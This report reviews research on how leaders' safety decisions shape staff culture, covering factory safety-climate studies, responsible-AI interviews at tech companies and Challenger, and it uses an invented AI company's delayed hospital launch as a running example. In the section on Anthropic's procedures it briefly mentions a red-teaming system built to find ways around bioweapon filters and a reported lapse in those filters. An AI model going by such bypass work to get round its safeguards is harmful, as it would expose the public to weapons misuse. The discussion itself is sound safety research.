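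A survey taken before the accidents doesn't settle what causes what either. An old plant with a small maintenance budget is likely to be untidy, to have staff who doubt management, and to have had fires last year and to have more next year. Its climate score would then predict next year's fires without causing them.

Halbesleben and colleagues' test is weak evidence against reverse causation. They fitted two models to their three surveys. In one, a head nurse's integrity leads to safer behaviour, which leads to fewer injuries. In the other, injuries come first and lower the integrity ratings. The first model fitted the data well and the second badly, which they took as support for their theory. But the raw correlations were similar in both directions. Early integrity ratings had a correlation of −0.19 with the number of later injuries, and early injuries had one of −0.21 with later integrity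 ratings. The reported fit is also odd, because they built the reverse model by adding paths to a simpler one. Adding paths normally can't make a model fit worse, yet the reverse model fitted much worse.

Researchers get better evidence when they change how supervisors behave and measure the effects, or when they assign leaders at random in a laboratory.

### Experiments with leaders

The economists Simon Gächter and Elke Renner studied leaders in a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot. In a typical version, four players each have 20 tokens, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44, so each player is tempted to hold back. In Gächter and Renner's version, one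 member contributes first and the others see the amount before deciding.

At the start, leaders strongly affected how much followers gave and what they expected of one another. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done than to the leader's latest contribution. A leader who began badly could do little to repair the damage by giving more later. At the invented AI company, the executive's first few decisions might matter more than later ones, because the testers will later be following each other's example. The calculation in which each costly delay raises staff's trust by a predictable amount does not account for this.

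In a laboratory experiment on dishonesty published in 2017, Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues set up small firms in which cheating raised the firm's earnings at the expense of others. They chose leaders at random and let them make statements to their group and decide how to share out money within it. The leaders affected how much their groups cheated. Because they were chosen at random, the result can't come from honest people choosing honest bosses, which is possible in any survey of real companies.

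This control makes the experiments less realistic. The players are usually strangers who meet for an hour or two and can lose only a few pounds or dollars. None of them risks a promotion by objecting, and no leader risks losing a contract. The experiments show that leaders can change how cooperative and honest followers are, but not how large the change would be when a delay would lose the company a hospital group as a customer, or how long it would last.

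### What carries over to AI companies

Staff in a factory and in an AI company face much the same daily choices, such as whether to finish a check or meet a deadline, and whether to bring a manager bad news. Griffin and Curcuruto report evidence that safety climate may generalise across industries, though they note that some industries have copied safety practices that didn't fit them. They find much less research across national cultures, since most published studies come from Western and especially English-speaking countries. The findings are therefore a better guide to a company in California than to one in China.

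Staff at AI companies see harm less often than workers in other hazardous industries. When workers can see injuries, an accident can show them that they were wrong to believe management cares about safety. A tester at the invented company may never hear that a patient in another city took the wrong dose months after the launch. With fewer accidents to learn from, AI staff may give leaders' visible choices more weight, and they may also misjudge their leaders for longer.

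There is little industrial evidence on the rarest and worst events. Payne and colleagues had to leave out the most serious incidents, such as those with more than $150,000 of property damage, because the 62 sites they studied had too few to analyse. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate had a correlation of −0.08 with later injuries when studies counted only those serious enough for official US records, and −0.26 when they also counted minor ones. The first figure comes from only two samples, so the difference may be chance. But companies can't assume that a climate that prevents minor injuries would also prevent an AI model from helping someone build a weapon.

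The people at risk also differ. A factory worker who removes a machine guard risks his own hand, and the study of nurses measured injuries to the nurses, not to their patients. Leaders who show such workers that safety comes first are giving them permission to protect themselves, which most people want to do anyway. An AI tester is protecting strangers and may need more encouragement from leaders, or may respond to it less. Fires and chemical spills are closer to the AI case because they can harm people outside the plant. In the study of those incidents, management's attention to safety in audits did not predict any of them, but the prompt correction of problems predicted some. An AI company that wanted to learn from this study might start by asking staff how quickly the faults they report are fixed.

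AI staff can also leave more easily. The nurses had worked for their hospitals for an average of ten years, and the employees in the survey of 33 organisations had spent an average of twelve years in their current jobs. A researcher whom several AI companies want to hire doesn't need to stay that long with leaders she distrusts. She may be more willing to object, since she can find another job if it goes badly. She may also resign, and then a survey of the remaining staff will show more trust in the leaders even though none of them has changed their mind.

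He and colleagues draw on a theory that describes this process, in which an organisation's climate depends on the kinds of people it attracts, selects and keeps. It is easy to miss in studies of long-serving employees. Halbesleben and colleagues, for instance, excluded 34 nurses who had changed units or head nurses during the study, and some of them may have moved because of the head nurse. In an AI company, a leader's decision to launch a model despite objections might have its largest effect on which employees stay to test the next one.

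## How does a decision at the top reach everyday work?

A tester at the invented company may meet the executive twice a year, but he talks to his own manager every day. Suppose the executive delays the hospital launch while his manager keeps praising whoever finishes fastest. The tester then gets two different messages about what the company wants, and he hears his manager's far more often. The psychologist Dov Zohar and his colleagues have studied which message workers follow, first by surveying factories and later by changing what supervisors said.

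### Two climates in one factory

Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized factories, which made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. Each worker answered two sets of 27 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used 16 from each set for scoring. One set was about top management, for example whether it reacts quickly when workers report a hazard. The other was about the worker's direct superior, for example whether he often talks about safety during the week. They averaged the first set by factory to score company climate, and the second by work group to score group climate.

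Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments and recorded what share of the behaviour they saw was safe, so the study doesn't rely on workers' own accounts. The average was 66%.

Company climate correlated weakly with safe behaviour (0.20), and group climate correlated more strongly (0.38). When Zohar and Luria put both into the same model, the link between company climate and behaviour shrank until it could have been chance. They conclude that top management's priorities affect workers' behaviour only through the work group's priorities. The correlations fit this fairly well. Company climate and group climate correlated at 0.41, so if the group were the only route, company climate and behaviour should correlate at about 0.41 × 0.38, or 0.16, which is close to the observed 0.20.

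The test could have missed a small direct effect. Workers also rated both levels of management in one sitting, so the survey can't show that top managers' priorities caused supervisors' priorities.

Top managers did seem to affect equipment more directly. A safety inspector scored each factory on hazards such as noise, fire and toxic materials, which depend on what top management does. Those scores had a correlation of 0.46 with company climate and 0.20 with group climate. Similarly, if the invented executive switches off medical answers in the assistant, patients stop receiving wrong doses from it that day, whatever her managers think. But whether a tester reports the next failure depends much more on the managers.

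### Why supervisors have room to choose

Zohar and Luria trace supervisors' discretion to several sources. Procedures rarely cover every situation, and they conflict with one another because supervisors have to deliver both speed and care. Supervisors also interpret the rules according to their own beliefs and get on better with some workers than with others.

Zohar and Luria's earlier paper, *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (2004), examined how supervisors use this discretion in army field units. Groups ranked safety higher if their supervisors more often chose it when it conflicted with the mission. This is closer to the claim about leaders' choices than most climate research, since it concerns decisions that traded safety against another goal. But the leaders were the soldiers' immediate superiors, not generals.

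In UNC Executive Development's interview *Closing the Gap*, management professor Dave Hofmann calls such choices "micro decisions." He thinks middle managers often decide against safety because the chance of an accident seems abstract, while they answer for a budget or a delivery every quarter.

Supervisors can also use their discretion to make work safer. Among the groups whose safety climate differed sharply from their factory's, 84% had a better one, which suggests that many supervisors cared more about safety than their bosses did. Zohar and Luria suspect that top managers tolerate this as long as it doesn't slow production much. The 84% figure is hard to interpret because workers on average gave their supervisors a lower score (3.37) than top management (3.69). Still, a careful manager could protect a tester at a company whose executives launch too soon, at least until a large contract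 is at stake.

### A trial of what supervisors say

Zohar and Polachek tested the last step, from supervisor to worker, in an experiment at a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers in 26 teams. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback, and the other 13 received none. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with a randomly chosen one from the comparison group. At an opening meeting, the manufacturing manager told all the supervisors that the project was meant to narrow the gap between the company's formal safety policy and practice on the shop floor.

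Students then phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times during the working day and asked about their latest conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor, on a scale from 1 to 3. In slides about the trial, Zohar (2014) gives "Take a break if you're tired" as an example of a safety message and "This job must be completed on time" as a speed message.

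Each supervisor in the feedback group had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. He saw his team's ratings as three bars on a chart, beside the average for the other supervisors in his group, and set a target for each bar to reach by the next session. The graduate students who ran the sessions pointed out that workers may misunderstand what a supervisor means, but they didn't suggest any targets.

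| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in supervisor's last conversation (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in supervisor's last conversation (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' account of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
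| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Outside auditors' safety score (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The auditors' score is the most convincing result, because the two auditors didn't know which teams were in which group. Workers in the comparison group also said they behaved more safely afterwards, perhaps because the phone calls had made them think about safety. Zohar and Polachek report gains in teamwork too, but some average ratings of teamwork messages are below 1, the lowest answer a worker could give, so those figures probably contain an error.

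The supervisors changed how they talked, and safety climate improved without any visible sacrifice on their part. This doesn't fit well with the idea that staff learn mainly from sacrifices. One explanation is that workers can check a remark about today's job the same afternoon but may wait years to check a statement on a website. Zohar and Polachek argue that workers treat the new message as real only after it holds up in daily work. They had no production figures, so the trial can't show whether output fell as safety improved.

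The trial covered one plant and measured effects for only two months after the feedback ended. Zohar and Polachek planned to return after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners. They expect that a similar change among senior managers would spread to the levels below, but they worked only with the lowest level of management.

An earlier trial also involved the managers above supervisors. In Zohar (2002), *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Their section managers saw the same figures and used them to tell the supervisors that safety came first. Most research stops below that level. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, note that earlier experiments concentrated on how supervisors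 deal with employees. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) included ten studies that tried to improve safety climate and none that tried to change safety culture. The evidence is therefore strongest on how supervisors influence workers and thin on how a chief executive's decisions reach supervisors.

### The hospital launch, one level at a time

If the executive holds the launch for six weeks because of the Spanish dose answers, the message has to pass through several people before it affects what a tester does the following spring.

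It can get lost in her own announcement, if she writes only that the launch has moved "to improve quality".

The product lead for the hospital version reports to her, and his target is to sign three hospital groups by the end of the quarter. If she moves the deadline back six weeks, he can accept the delay. If she doesn't, he has to make up the time, and he may ask the teams to shorten the tests on the next feature. This breaks no rule, and he may sincerely support her decision, but his teams will still conclude that a safety delay means more work for them later.

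The testing manager then has to decide what to do about the tester who found the failure. She could praise him in front of the team and ask him to design the Spanish tests for the next model. Or she could move him to writing documentation, with a kind word about his stressful month. She may be trying to protect him, but his colleagues will see that the man who stopped the launch no longer tests models.

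In spring, one of those colleagues finds a smaller failure two days before a release. She remembers the executive's announcement last year and what happened to him. If she calls the failure a known limitation, nobody will know that the executive's decision didn't change what she did.

If the executive, the product lead and the testing manager each have an 80% chance of acting in a way that supports the message, and all three must do so, it reaches the team intact only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). This is a rough estimate, and the chance is higher where a good manager makes up for a bad target, as many of the supervisors in the 36 factories may have done. It is lower in a large company with more layers of management.

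### What carries the decision down

When a company fixes its release criteria before anyone runs the test, each manager has less to decide. Zohar and Luria's factory survey offers some support for this. They asked workers how repetitive their jobs were and how closely they had to follow detailed procedures. Groups with more routine, rule-bound work behaved somewhat more safely (a correlation of 0.21), and their climate followed the company's slightly more closely. Group climates also varied less within factories that had more such work, but with only 36 factories, that result could be due to chance.

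Detailed procedures were almost unrelated to how much members of a group agreed about safety (0.04). Zohar and Luria reason that agreement comes from consistent rules, and a company can have many rules that conflict. For example, the invented company could set a strict limit on dose errors and pay a bonus for launching on time. Testing AI models is much less repetitive than factory work, so the finding may not apply to it.

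Frontier AI companies adopted their safety frameworks partly to carry leaders' decisions into everyday work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by one of the people who developed the idea, describes the frameworks as "forcing functions". If a company declares that training a model with certain capabilities is unsafe without certain safeguards, it has a reason to build those safeguards quickly. Anthropic counts this as a past success of its own policy, though version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to meet its safety standards whatever its rivals did.

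The case for written reasons is mostly inference. *A Culture That Cares* (Anna, 2025), an opinion article in a safety journal, cites a 2022 study by Fruhen and colleagues on the motives workers see behind a supervisor's commitment to safety. Workers said they followed rules and took part in safety activities more only when they thought the supervisor genuinely cared about them. They did less of both when they thought the supervisor was protecting his figures or cutting costs. Staff guess at a motive if nobody gives them one. A note that names the failed test and the contract at risk would make it harder for a manager to pass the delay off as a technical hitch, but neither of Zohar's trials tested such notes.

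The evidence on targets and bonuses is indirect. Production pressure was associated with more risk-taking in the survey by Ghezzi and colleagues. Zohar's 2002 trial had section managers ask supervisors about safety every week, but neither of his trials changed a production target. Anna also cites a 2016 study in which a scheme to recognise safe work improved safety climate, and warns against rewarding low injury counts because workers may stop reporting injuries. The equivalent mistake at an AI company would be a bonus for launches with no blocking failures, which would pay testers to find fewer of them.

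On this evidence, giving every employee the authority to stop work is only a recommendation. Anna proposes it without testing it, and in the chemical company that Payne and colleagues studied, staff's answers about whether operators could shut down equipment were not linked to incidents. A tester who uses a formal right to stop a launch still has to work for the manager whose launch it was.

Protected reporting has slightly better support. The nurses who felt able to speak openly to their head nurse later reported a larger share of their injuries, but a company can't create that kind of relationship with a boss by opening a hotline. An anonymous channel also gives little protection in a team of six, where the manager can guess who wrote. Anna recommends that managers respond to a concern as urgently as they would to an injury. This fits the finding that the chemical company's sites had fewer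 incidents of some kinds where someone promptly corrected safety problems.

### Anthropic's written procedures

Anthropic wrote several of these procedures into the February 2026 version of its scaling policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on models, and must also make sure the work has enough resources and handle reports that the company has broken the policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

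The procedure lets staff report a breach of the policy but not stop a launch, and it doesn't cover harms outside the policy, such as wrong drug doses.

In the February version, Anthropic also promised to share final, unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. The reports contain the company's reasons for thinking that a model's benefits justify its risks, so staff could compare the reasoning with what they saw at work. In July, Anthropic narrowed the promise to at least 200 employees, and the rest now receive a version with minimal redactions. The company said that as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share so widely. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but most staff now have to trust that the redacted passages wouldn't change their minds.

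Anthropic publishes safety goals with deadlines. It acknowledges in its policy that such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it hopes that public deadlines will help the work compete for people and money. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline. The goals are not binding, and the policy does not tie managers' bonuses or launch dates to them.

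The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

Even a detailed policy can fail to reach daily work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in the filters that lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. Its policy requires each risk report to list notable departures from the practices described in the previous one, so staff could learn of the lapse from their own employer.

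## What have studies inside technology companies found?

Most of what researchers know about responsible AI work comes from interviews and surveys of the people who do it. Six studies include 135 interviews, mostly with product managers, engineers and ethics specialists, and two surveys add about 700 people. People report more responsible AI work where they think their leaders are committed to it. Many also say their company's principles have little effect on what it launches. But none of these researchers followed staff through a particular costly decision, so they didn't test whether a leader's choice changes what employees believe.

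### Product managers and their leaders

Product managers decide what a team works on and when. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied how people in this job handle generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry. They also ran a paid online survey of 303 people. About half of these respondents called themselves product managers, and the rest included marketers, designers and engineers. Only a fifth worked in IT.

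Respondents marked which of eight responsible practices they had adopted. 47% had protected data privacy, 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A fifth had adopted none of the eight. The list did not include delaying a launch, so the survey did not measure the practice that most obviously requires a company to give something up.

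Respondents also said whether their workplace had committed leaders, responsible AI principles, a policy on generative AI and clear incentives. Smith and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the likelihood of each practice changed with each of these conditions, holding the other conditions, company size and industry fixed. Committed leaders, principles and policies were each associated with a higher likelihood of all eight practices. Incentives were associated with a higher likelihood of six, and their links with the other two, protecting privacy and transparency work, could have been due to chance.

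The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 people in 100 take ethics training, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 7.06 raises the odds to about 1.77, which corresponds to 64 people in 100, so training becomes about three times as likely, not seven times. In general, an odds ratio *r* turns a chance *p* into *rp*/(1 − *p* + *rp*). The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest odds ratios for each condition, using invented starting points of 20% and 50%.

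| Condition and practice | Odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment, weakest link | 1.94 | 33% | 66% |
| Leadership commitment, strongest link | 4.42 | 52% | 82% |
| Principles and protecting data privacy | 1.83 | 31% | 65% |
| Principles and ethics training | 7.06 | 64% | 88% |
| Policy and auditing AI tools | 2.20 | 35% | 69% |
| Policy and adversarial testing | 14.44 | 78% | 94% |

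Smith and colleagues write that such conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but that figure refers to the odds, not the probability. Only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so a few different answers could have changed the 14.44 estimate considerably.

Principles did roughly as well as leadership commitment in this survey, perhaps because many respondents worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, where responsible AI principles are probably rarer and employees learn more from them. The argument that staff learn little from principles assumes that nearly every company has them. Smith and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they can't test with their data. A company that issues principles may start a training course at the same time, and one that writes a policy may also introduce adversarial testing. The largest odds ratios would then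 reflect groups of measures that companies adopt together.

The interviews show why a product manager might wait for a signal from senior leaders. Colleagues often treat product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is fit to launch, but the product managers interviewed saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by someone more senior. Some assumed that another team had already checked for harm. If engineers think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks an executive decides, a problem can reach the launch date without anyone having decided what to do about it.

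### Why the survey can't show that leaders caused the practices

Smith and colleagues asked each person about leaders and practices together, and only once, so the results can't establish cause and effect. Committed leaders may well have caused the practices, but a team could also have won over its executive by running audits for a year, or a large customer could have demanded both the commitment and the practices.

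Each respondent also described both the company and his or her own conduct, and people differ in how readily they tick boxes. Suppose 100 respondents tick boxes readily, 100 do so reluctantly, and leaders have no effect. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second tick "committed leaders", and the same shares tick "tested for bias", the combined data will show an odds ratio of 2.0, which is about the lowest figure for leadership in the real survey. Reaching the highest, 4.42, would take shares of about 80% and 20%. Ticking habits alone are therefore unlikely to explain the strongest results, but they could explain some of the weaker ones.

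In the survey, 77% of respondents said that unclear ideas of responsibility made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, while 27% said they faced no difficulties. These figures add up to 104%, so unless one of them is a misprint, some people must have ticked both, which is a small sign of careless answering.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on people's own reports and didn't observe anyone at work. Google funded their research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to interviewees on the understanding that it wouldn't see the data. In a second survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer asked 414 people in AI jobs in 43 countries about their knowledge of ethics and their practices. They note that researchers know little about how a team's organisation shapes its perceptions.

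### Approval without goals or money

People who promote responsible AI inside companies often have leaders who say they support it. For *RAI Advocacy*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 such advocates. Responsible AI was part of the official job of only eight. Six others volunteered for formal work on it, such as training product teams, and the remaining eight raised concerns as they came up.

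One advocate said their leaders always claimed to love responsible AI, but didn't include it in the company's formal goals or give people much recognition for it. Another felt deflated to realise that the company could spend more but chose not to. Both judged the company's actual priorities by its targets and budgets. Smith and colleagues heard much the same from product managers, one of whom said promotions depended on shipping products.

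The advocates adapted to this. Some avoided the phrase "responsible AI" with product teams and talked about good design or what might go wrong in a year's time. Others linked their requests to customer trust. At companies where a committee could block a release, advocates could cite its minimum standard, but many preferred not to. One compared the policy to a hammer and recommended light taps. These tactics take skill, but new employees who watch them also learn that arguing openly for safety is a poor way to get a hearing.

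Executives sometimes responded to evidence. One advocate showed them a table of about 50 responsible AI tasks, all marked red because the company was at the most basic stage on each. The executives wanted to improve at once, and the advocate could then say what staff and time this would take. So in some companies leaders may be less indifferent than their staff assume, and not have seen the problem in a form they are used to.

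Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at the same company as two of the researchers. That helped people speak candidly, but it means the study mostly describes one firm. Duran and colleagues heard very similar concerns from the other six, whom they found partly through recommendations. Self-described advocates have also chosen a cause that often meets resistance, so they may notice reluctance more than their colleagues do.

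Companies outside the technology industry report similar problems. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2025), Viganò, Hauser and colleagues interviewed 11 people in Switzerland in 2024, nine in responsible AI jobs and two academics who advise companies. They then discussed the results with 13 people at a workshop. The most common difficulty was money, since many companies had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated the time it takes. Responsibility was spread across legal, IT and other departments, with little involvement from top managers. One interviewee said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks.

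Viganò and colleagues note that organisations prefer to tackle problems whose effects they can observe, because managers can then demonstrate success. This helps explain why a delay is hard to defend at the invented company, which can count six weeks of lost sales but not the patients who avoided a wrong dose. The Swiss study was a small pilot, and several interviewees worked for consultancies or a compliance provider, which have a commercial interest in the task being difficult.

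Engineers may also recognise a risk but not act on it because of workplace culture, according to *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, a 2026 University of Manchester press release about the conference paper *Who Governs the Builders?*. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey. Until then, their work offers a plausible explanation but does not measure how common the problem is.

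### Finding a problem and getting it fixed

Ethics specialists can often measure a harm without anyone's permission, but they need a product team to fix it. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) reached this conclusion in *Minimum Viable Ethics* from interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies.

Measuring a problem rarely conflicts with a product team's goals, but fixing it may delay the product or remove a feature. One team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, then found that engineers could see the result and continue without changing anything. One company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but a scientist it brought in to reduce harms before a major launch was told there were three months left and, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you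 think."

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that leaders' backing matters more for organisational practices than for technical ones. An ethics team with its own engineers can build a bias test and offer it to any willing product team. But a rule that every product must pass a review before release affects many teams, and usually becomes standard only if leaders impose it. At some companies, reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part until leaders made reviews compulsory.

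Smith and colleagues group the practices differently and reach a partly different answer. They found that bias testing, audits and adversarial testing, which are largely technical, tended to have stronger links with leadership and incentives than simple steps such as asking what data a model was trained on. The results probably differ because the studies asked people in different jobs. An ethics engineer can run a bias test alone, but a product manager has to find someone to run it and pay for their time. Neither result measures how much leaders' backing matters, because Ahlawat and colleagues rely on their reading of the interviews, and Smith and colleagues' odds ratios have the weaknesses of a single survey.

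Interviewees in the 2023 study said that legal risk and public crises reliably got product teams to act. One said that if a single lawyer said regulation required a step, that would override any executive's disagreement. Where neither applied, interviewees presented ethics as a matter of product quality. This works when the fairer product is also the better one, but not in a safety trade-off. A manager who worked on fairness said that without legal risk, and with a strong downside for the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

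Interviewees at some companies described executives who gave ethics teams staff and money, or who backed a fix against the wishes of the product's leaders. Depending on executives' support also made the teams fragile, and several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews. The timing of the layoffs may have made their accounts gloomier. Ahlawat and colleagues also interviewed only people who worked on ethics, so the study lacks the product managers' reasons for overruling them.

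### When policy, practice and outcome come apart

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found decoupling at technology companies, including a form in which staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the outcome. The invented company would be an example if it tested every model in Spanish, as promised, and then launched it regardless of the results. A reviewer who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure would miss the problem.

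One study drew on 25 interviews, most of them with people who worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events in 2022. Interviewees found most colleagues friendly towards ethics work, but ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because leaders set those dates and product managers controlled the time and money. Companies also judged people by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce an equivalent. One interviewee had been told that everything would change if the chief executive made a fairness measure one of the company's main targets.

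Frequent reorganisations were another obstacle. One intern had three bosses in three months, and ethics staff lost the contacts they relied on for influence. Staff who change managers every few months may also never see the stable pattern that Zohar and Luria expect them to learn from.

Some people outside the ethics teams saw little need for them or knew little about them. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

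The companies had few formal procedures for objecting, so individuals took the risk themselves. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem emerged near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself. Interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022), a study of job advertisements and interviews, cites one writer's view that bravery is the most important quality in an AI ethicist.

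Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to describe them, while contented employees may have had less reason to reply, so the results could be skewed in either direction. One of the four researchers worked at Google, and most of these studies were done by researchers with some tie to the industry. Such ties help researchers gain access and trust but may discourage them from naming companies.

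### How much had changed since 2019

The earliest of these interviews took place in late 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Eleven volunteered to do responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their companies acted only under pressure from bad publicity or the law. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

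In several of these organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. The volunteers' work came before the leaders' commitment, but a survey taken after the team existed would have found both, and a reader could easily have concluded that the leaders started the work.

By 2023, some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied required ethics reviews before release and had senior leaders who read the documents closely. Duran and colleagues' interviewees could sometimes rely on a committee with the power to stop a launch. Formal procedures therefore seem to have spread, although each research team recruited its own participants and none followed the same companies over time. Complaints about launch dates, missing goals and unrewarded work barely changed. At a workshop that Rakova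 and colleagues held for people interested in responsible AI, participants recommended giving staff at several levels the power to veto a product. There are few signs in the later interviews that companies did this.

### No measurement before and after a decision

None of the studies reported here measured employees' beliefs about their leaders' priorities both before and after a specific costly decision. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research that traces causal links between companies' practices and ethical outcomes.

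The interviews include some real trade-offs. In one, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team refused to give up a feature it wanted to sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The invented executive faces a similar choice, but this account comes from one scientist on the ethics side and doesn't cover what other staff concluded about the company. Asking them later wouldn't fully solve this, because people who know how a dispute ended may misremember what they expected.

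A company could collect part of the evidence itself. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product change is approved despite exceeding the limit on a bias measure. This count would show the company's priorities in practice more directly than interviews would. Someone would still have to ask staff whether they had noticed these approvals, ideally before the next disputed launch.

The researchers mostly recruited people who manage products or work on fairness, privacy and similar harms, and none set out to study the teams that test frontier models for severe risks. Employees on those teams may trust a delay more than the interviewees would, or they may have seen enough exceptions to trust it less.

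## What culture forms when leaders do not accept costs for safety?

Suppose the executive at the invented company launches on time, with the warning in small print. The hospital group signs, and for months nobody traces a wrong dose to the assistant. The tester who found the Spanish failure now knows that a result four times over the limit doesn't stop a launch. On the next model he measures 3 wrong answers in 100 and reports this as "slightly above target", because a blunter phrase would start an argument he expects to lose. By the third model, his team thinks of 3 in 100 as normal for Spanish, though the company's website still promises to release nothing until it is safe for everyone. One colleague keeps objecting, is told she is difficult to work with, and takes a job elsewhere.

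Organisations can come to neglect safety without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter. The best evidence of this comes from inquiries into disasters at NASA, BP and Boeing. Investigators questioned staff at length and read internal documents, which outsiders have rarely been able to do at an AI company.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one booster rocket. The joint had also malfunctioned on earlier flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), which reviews the original inquiry, neither NASA nor the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, tested the joint well enough to find out why. Managers at both came to see the fault as an acceptable risk, although it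 violated a design requirement.

In her 1996 study of the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers notice that a part isn't behaving as designed and find a reason to accept it this once. When the flight comes back safely, they treat its return as evidence that a slightly worse result is acceptable too. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. As Kroll and colleagues summarise her work, social, political and economic conditions had obscured the safety concerns. If she is right, leaders can start this process without knowingly choosing the schedule over safety, because schedule pressure changes what people count as safe.

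The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the original inquiry, noticed the same drift in the rules for certifying flights. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer who now works on AI standards, quotes his remark that officials altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights could go ahead on time. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 100,000, or one loss in about 270 years of daily launches. Its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. The shuttle program ended with 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

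On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold and recommended a delay. NASA managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers agreed to launch. The inquiry found that NASA had made the contractor prove the launch was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe. A manager at the invented company would do the same by asking the tester to show that the 4 wrong answers in 100 that he found would hurt a patient. Few testers could prove that before a launch, so most objections would fail.

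NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The inquiry had recommended giving the office direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA didn't do so, and each space centre kept a safety organisation that reported to its own director. In the decade before 2003, the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, while the schedule for building the International Space Station increasingly set the launch dates.

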